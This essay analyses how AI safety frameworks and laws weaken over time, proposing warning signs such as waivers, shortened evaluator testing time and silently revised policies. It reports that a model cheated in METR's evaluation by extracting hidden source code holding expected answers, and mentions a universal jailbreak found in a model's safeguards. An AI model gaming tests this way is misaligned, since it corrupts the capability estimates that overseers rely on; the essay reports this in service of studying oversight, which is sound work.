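The founding of the National Organization for Women fits a pattern that Galvin and Hacker find in American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance. When a policy stops working as intended, the groups that formed around it have to adapt or decline, and new groups form to represent people the old ones serve poorly. If Congress is deadlocked, both old and new groups turn to the states, the courts or government agencies.

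The alternatives they win are usually second best, because the alternatives have to work around a policy still in force. These alternatives differ from place to place and may conflict with one another. Old and new groups also tend to quarrel over tactics and territory. Over time, these complications can persuade even some of those who gained from drift that reform would be better. Congress eventually passed major reforms of health care and welfare, but not of labour law or disability insurance.

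State AI laws fit parts of this pattern well. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, so advocates turned to California and New York. Gallagher explains that legislators could pass something only by working with the industry's existing approach, so both states require developers to follow frameworks they write themselves. The new laws therefore have some of the weaknesses of the voluntary system. New organisations have also formed, including the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which is starting to build the means for independent checks.

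Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so the law can't be a response to either. It makes more sense as a response to federal law that had not kept up with AI, which is drift in a broader sense.

The lawsuits of November 2026 also fit Galvin and Hacker's account only partly. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers under California's laws against unfair business practices, as Claims Journal reported. Galvin and Hacker would expect plaintiffs to use an old, general law in a state where Congress's inaction matters less. But California's own suit against OpenAI, reported by the Los Angeles Times, followed the Hugging Face break-in and responded more to that sudden event than to the slow decline of a rule.

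Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that three proposals in Congress would go further than a workaround: each would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had become law by early December, and Galvin and Hacker note that major reform is rare and often depends on a crisis or a change in political power. In March, by contrast, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without creating federal requirements for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher. If Congress did that, opponents of weak safeguards would lose the states as a venue, where they have had the most success.

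AI also differs from Galvin and Hacker's cases in who does the organising. Women who complained to the EEOC already knew how discrimination had harmed them. The catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent have no victims yet, so experts and campaigners have to act on behalf of people who may not see themselves as harmed. There is also less time to notice and organise, because a compute threshold can lose most of its value in a year, while the changes Galvin and Hacker studied unfolded over decades.

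## Early signs that a safeguard no longer works

Regulators and journalists who wait for a crash, a scandal or a repeal will find out too late to do much about a failed safeguard. To find out sooner, they need to count something while the safeguard still looks intact, and what to count depends on how it is likely to fail.

Rocco and Thurston offer four indicators for telling drift, layering and conversion apart: how ambiguous the rule was at the start, how existing structures induce change, what resources the people who want change have, and what the outcome is.

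Anyone reading the Glass-Steagall Act in 1933 could see that "engaged principally" was ambiguous and expect a dispute over its meaning, which suggests a risk of conversion. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is much less open to dispute, so it is more likely to drift, especially since only the legislature can currently change it and doing nothing is easier than passing a bill.

Resources matter because each kind of change requires different ones. The Federal Reserve Board had the authority to interpret section 20. Boeing had thousands of engineers to do work that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacked the resources to do itself. A legislator who likes an outdated threshold needs only enough votes to block an amendment. The outcome, such as new text beside the old or a new use of the old text, then helps confirm which kind of change occurred.

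Rocco and Thurston designed these indicators for research on gradual change and checked them against existing studies of political economy, so nobody has shown that they predict anything about AI. But an observer can assess the three indicators other than the outcome on the day a commitment is made and decide which signs to watch.

### What to count

| Sign | What to count | Where the data come from | What it points to | Innocent explanation |
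|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bind rate | Decisions the safeguard changed, as a share of those it reviewed | Review minutes, release records, planted test cases | Decoupling | Engineers fix problems before the review |
| Repeated waivers | Waivers granted, as a share of the occasions when the rule applied | Waiver logs, approval records | Conversion | The rule catches harmless cases that its drafters didn't foresee |
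| New exceptions | Exceptions in each version, and how often anyone has used them | Archived policies, public notices | Layering | The safeguard no longer reduces the risk because rivals have created it anyway |
| Falling capacity ratio | The overseer's staff or budget per developer | Budgets, published agreements | Drift | Better tools let the same staff do more |
| Vacant posts | Empty posts, and how long each has been empty | Staff lists, appointment notices | Drift | Ordinary turnover |
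| Models outside the rule's scope | Leading new models that the rule doesn't cover, as a share of all leading new models | Compute disclosures, regulators' lists | Drift | The drafters only wanted to cover the largest models |
| Less time for testing | Working days that outside evaluators had with a nearly final model | System cards, evaluators' reports | Drift or decoupling | The evaluators had already tested a very similar model |
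| Changes just before a threshold | Days between a change to the rule and the decision it affects | Dated policies, release dates | Conversion, or displacement of one clause | The new model exposed a genuine flaw in the rule |
| "Must" becomes "may" | Obligations that became weaker, and those that became stronger | Archived policies | Displacement of individual clauses | A law or another document now contains the stricter duty |
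| Silent revision | Material changes missing from the developer's account, as a share of all material changes | Archived policies, changelogs | Decoupling, though weakly | The writers summarised the revision by theme |

Several of these counts mean little without a comparison. Mulloy's six waivers before Challenger were alarming because he waived the constraint every time it applied, whereas six waivers in 6,000 cases would be unremarkable.

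The date of a policy amendment is weak evidence that a safeguard no longer works, unless the amendment also loosens a duty that would have applied to the next model. Anthropic narrowed its insider-threat standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, but amendments can fall that close to a release by chance. If a developer released a model every 60 days and amended its policy on random dates, about 13% of the amendments would fall within the eight days before a release. Releases can be much closer together. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. With a release every 21 days, the share would be 38%.

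Counting the words "must" and "may" would miss many cases of an obligation becoming optional. The policy "we test every model" contains neither word, but Zhu treats it as an obligation of the strongest kind because a policy written in the present tense describes a standing practice. Numbers are also worth tracking, since Zhu repeatedly found that a numerical reference point had disappeared among 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds.

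Outsiders need little help from the developer to count the signs that depend on published text. They usually can't count waivers or calculate a bind rate, because both require internal records. But these two measures come closest to showing whether a safeguard affects decisions.

### How long evaluators get before a release

Testing time is one of the few signs that concern actual work and that outsiders can partly track. Evaluators have to adapt tests to a new model, fix software errors, run the tests, and interpret the results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, they can use existing tests and basic prompts but usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. The EU's Code of Practice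 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

The best-known claim about testing time is that it has fallen sharply. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 but gave testers only days with its new o3 model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which covers the same report, quotes a tester who thought OpenAI should have become more cautious as its models improved.

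The testing periods for GPT-4 and o3 are not quite comparable. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the periods that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026. miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of the results. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, but did not state how long each one had access. OpenAI reported that METR had 15 days to test o3, while METR reported three weeks, so at least one evaluator had more than a few days.

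The table combines some of miclchen's figures with METR's for two later models.

| Model | Date of release or report | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
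| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
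| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR's time rose from about a week to three weeks and then settled at around two. The British institute's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 look more worrying, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Testing time may have fallen before 2025, since OpenAI's outside testers worked on versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its release in May 2024. But that figure covers the whole testing campaign, and individual testers may have had much less.

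The evidence that evaluators get too little time is stronger than the evidence that they get less than before. None of the periods in the table reaches 20 business days. METR did receive GPT-5 four weeks before its release, but spent three of those weeks on the evaluation. Many developers publish no testing times at all, and those that do may give evaluators more time than the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside testers rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, and that access is at the developer's discretion.

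An evaluator given too little time can fail to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 only twelve days before the release and gave no formal assessment of the model.

A test may be short for innocent reasons. An evaluator who has just examined a model's predecessor may need only to check what has changed. Longer tests also take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer can partly make up for a short test by giving evaluators more information or deeper access, such as access to the probabilities a model assigns to possible words. They don't think these are full substitutes, because evaluators need time to use the extra access.

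### What a count of days leaves out

An evaluator may have enough time but test the wrong version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own outside testing had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks it had verified. The institute could not properly test that version. OpenAI's fix may well have worked, but the public had only the company's statement as evidence.

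Starting earlier can make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change a lot during a 20-day test. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 concern an early snapshot of the model and date from 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before METR published them. In the meantime, METR had completed a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It used much more internal information for that assessment and refers readers to it for a broader view. A count of days with the model would not reflect this greater access to internal information.

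More testing time doesn't help much if the tests are too easy. For its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. It would have needed harder tasks, which somebody has to build before the model arrives.

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published the same month, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours with 50% reliability. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considered neither estimate robust. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

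That evaluation also shows why an outside test may not amount to oversight. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed any conclusions and that the two had informally agreed to limit the review to confidentiality. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summaries of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, though METR signed off on the final text.

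In its account of external testing, OpenAI says it has given evaluators early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases direct access to a model's written reasoning. A useful record of testing time would include these details, along with when each evaluator received each version, how many people worked on it, and whether anyone outside the company tested the version released to the public.

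*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a different kind of delay that would make part of this easier to verify. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The fingerprint would establish which version the developer had and when the wait began, but not whether anyone had used the time well. A developer could therefore satisfy the rule by running a few weak tests and waiting.

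### Whether the signs come early

A sign is a useful warning only if somebody can see it before the failure. The four main historical cases differ widely in how visible the signs were beforehand.

| Safeguard | First publicly visible sign | Failure or repeal | Lead time | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-Steagall's separation of banking | The Federal Reserve Board's order of April 1987 | Repeal in November 1999 | About 12½ years | Anyone who read the order, including Congress and the securities firms that sued |
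| Challenger's O-ring rules | No clear public sign | Accident in January 1986 | None for the public | NASA managers and engineers at Thiokol |
| FAA certification of the 737 MAX | The 2005 rule letting companies choose certification staff | First crash in October 2018 | About 13 years | Anyone who followed aviation rules |
| Facebook's privacy assessments | The Guardian's report of December 2015 | Scandal in March 2018 | About 27 months | Newspaper readers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Facebook and PwC |

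Choosing the first sign is partly a matter of judgement. Counting from the Federal Reserve Board's first approvals in 1978 would add nine years to the Glass-Steagall figure, but few people would have seen those approvals as a warning.

The public had the longest notice where an agency had to publish a rule change, though these early signs were vague. The 2005 rule showed that Boeing would gain influence over certification, but not that the system would miss a dangerous flaw in a particular aircraft.

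Insiders had more specific warnings. A NASA official signed the first O-ring waiver 34 months before the Challenger accident, and Boeing's simulator test took place about six years before the first 737 MAX crash. If NASA had been required to publish its waivers, outsiders could at least have asked why it waived the same constraint before each launch.

The warning sign at Facebook was the Guardian's report, which came more than a year after Kogan's app had collected users' data in 2014. That was too late to protect those users, but the FTC still had 27 months before the scandal to ask why PwC had certified Facebook's controls for the period covering the data collection.

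Warning times seem to be shorter for AI commitments. Anthropic's pause commitment had 16 months and xAI's limit on dishonesty had ten, which could fall entirely between two annual reviews.

Noticing early that a safeguard is weakening doesn't ensure a response. Securities firms and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee saw the change to Glass-Steagall at once, but the law's separation of commercial and investment banking kept eroding. Many people in government thought the separation was no longer worth defending.

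### How much one sign is worth

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 safeguards are hollow, and that a particular sign appears in 70% of the hollow ones and 30% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented.

The sign will then appear in 140 hollow safeguards and 240 sound ones, so a safeguard that shows it has a 140/380, or about 37%, chance of being hollow. An observer may also check for a second sign that has the same rates and is independent of the first, meaning that within each group, seeing one sign doesn't change the probability of the other.

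| What the observer finds | Hollow safeguards | Sound safeguards | Probability of being hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One sign | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| Two independent signs | 98 | 72 | 58% |
| The first sign is absent | 60 | 560 | 10% |

One sign justifies asking questions, but the safeguard is still more likely to be sound than hollow. Even with two independent signs, there is a 42% chance that nothing is wrong. If someone looks properly for a sign and doesn't find it, that should be reassuring, as the last row shows.

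One event often produces several signs, so they are rarely independent. A budget cut can leave posts vacant, lower the capacity ratio and shorten tests. When a safety framework is rewritten, "must" can become "may" in a dozen places, and the announcement can omit most of the changes. A rushed release can lead to both a waiver and a short test.

As an extreme case, suppose that 90% of both the hollow and the sound safeguards with the first sign also have the second. Then 126 hollow safeguards and 216 sound ones have both signs, so the probability that a safeguard with both is hollow stays at 37%, and the second sign adds no information. Most real pairs of signs probably fall between this case and full independence.

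The same caution applies to sources. The Decoder and City AM both reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time, but both were relaying a Financial Times report, so their articles don't make that report more likely to be right.

A long list of signs creates another problem, because a critic is likely to find at least one even in a sound safeguard. If each of the ten signs in the table above appeared independently in 30% of sound safeguards, 97% of sound safeguards would show at least one. The critic should therefore report all ten results, including the signs that were absent and those that nobody could check. At the invented rates, a typical sound safeguard would show three signs and a typical hollow one seven, so the number of signs is much more informative than the presence of any single sign.

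Missing information needs separate treatment. A developer that publishes no waivers may have granted none, which would be reassuring, but it may also be keeping its waiver log private.

### Telling adaptation from hollowing out

In many of the innocent explanations, the safeguard has adapted. Developers learn which tests work, and a policy that never changed would soon be useless. According to an earlier assessment of safety frameworks that Zhu cites, outsiders can't distinguish adaptation from weakening without changelogs. Even a perfect changelog wouldn't be enough, because it shows changes to the text but not their effects.

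One way to check whether a change has weakened a safeguard is to compare what the earlier and current versions require in a particular case. If they require the same action, the change has had no practical effect so far. If the earlier version would have required a different action, but something else now serves the same purpose, the safeguard has probably adapted. If nothing now serves that purpose, the safeguard has hollowed out in that respect.

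For drift, where the text stays the same, the "earlier version" means the rule as it worked when somebody wrote it.

| Change | Would the earlier version have required a different action? | Does something else do that work? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic replaces most permission requests in Claude Code with an automatic classifier | Yes, a human would have had to approve each risky step | Yes, and the classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands | Adaptation |
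| Anthropic judges Claude Opus 4.6 to be below a research threshold | On a strict reading, yes, an "affirmative case" about its risks | Largely, since the sabotage risk report covers much of the same ground | Mostly adaptation |
| Efficient Claude models fall below SB 53's compute threshold | Yes, if models this capable used to exceed it, Anthropic would have owed a transparency report for each | For now, through system cards that Anthropic publishes voluntarily | The work continues without the duty |
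| xAI decides that its limit on dishonesty doesn't cover a coding model | Yes, it would have had to hold the model back or make it more honest | Nothing that xAI has made public | Hollowing out |

The SB 53 case is hard to judge because a substitute that depends on goodwill usually works as well as the safeguard it replaces, but may fail when the findings are embarrassing. An observer should therefore ask who could withdraw the substitute and how easily.

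The substitute also has to catch the same kind of problem as the safeguard it replaces. Anthropic's classifier allowed six commands that a human had rejected, which seems acceptable given its better overall record. It might not have been acceptable if all six had been of one especially dangerous type.

Some changes, such as the end of Anthropic's pause commitment, affect only situations that haven't arisen. The questions can still be applied to a plausible future case. Suppose Anthropic builds a model whose risks it considers unacceptable while its rivals are close behind. The old policy would probably have required a pause, at least if the competitor exception didn't apply, whereas the new one requires only a Risk Report. The report could serve part of the pause's purpose by alerting a government, but it would not stop Anthropic from proceeding with the model.

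A developer can run this exercise more easily than outsiders can. Before adopting a new version, it could apply both the old and new texts to its next model and publish any difference in what they require. If it believes the change is an adaptation, it could also name the measure that replaces the old one, which would give critics a specific claim to check.

Answering the two questions doesn't show whether a change is wise. The old duty may have cost a lot and protected nobody, as some economists thought Glass-Steagall did. In that case, a government or company could reasonably drop it without replacing it, preferably openly.

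### The trouble with studying failures

The Challenger, 737 MAX and Facebook cases are well known because something went wrong, and Glass-Steagall is well known partly because Congress repealed its central provisions. A sample like this can show how often a sign appears in safeguards that failed, but not how often it appears in safeguards that worked (the 30% in the invented example).

If waivers appear in 70% of hollow safeguards and 70% of sound ones, seeing a waiver leaves the probability that a safeguard is hollow at its initial 20%. NASA's rules allowed waivers, and presidential commissions don't normally investigate the ones that precede safe flights. Without knowing how common waivers were before safe flights, one can't tell how much a waiver should have worried anyone.

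Investigators also look harder for warning signs after a disaster. The House committee's staff spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX. Nobody investigates an airliner that way when it has flown safely for thirty years. Even if both aircraft had the same number of warning signs in their files, the public record would contain far more for the one that crashed.

A safeguard can also look sound when nothing has tested it. Before January 1986, a researcher comparing safety rules would have counted the shuttle's O-ring constraint as a success, because all six flights under waiver had landed safely. Some AI safety frameworks may be in the same position now.

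A better study would choose its safeguards before anyone knew how they would turn out, record all ten signs on fixed dates, and check the results some years later. Zhu's collection is a good start because it includes the uncontroversial frameworks too, but it doesn't record whether any framework changed a decision.

Twelve frameworks are also too few to estimate rates precisely. If a sign appeared in seven of ten hollow safeguards, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 40% to 89%. Researchers would need to add older safeguards from other industries, such as Responsible Care, which King and Lenox studied by comparing chemical companies inside and outside the program. They would then need to assess how well the results apply to AI.

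Researchers could test whether these signs predict failure without waiting for disasters. They would record the signs for a large number of review processes, plant cases that each process ought to stop, and see which signs went with a low catch rate. For boards that decide on only a few model releases a year, interpreting the evidence will probably remain a matter of judgement for some time.
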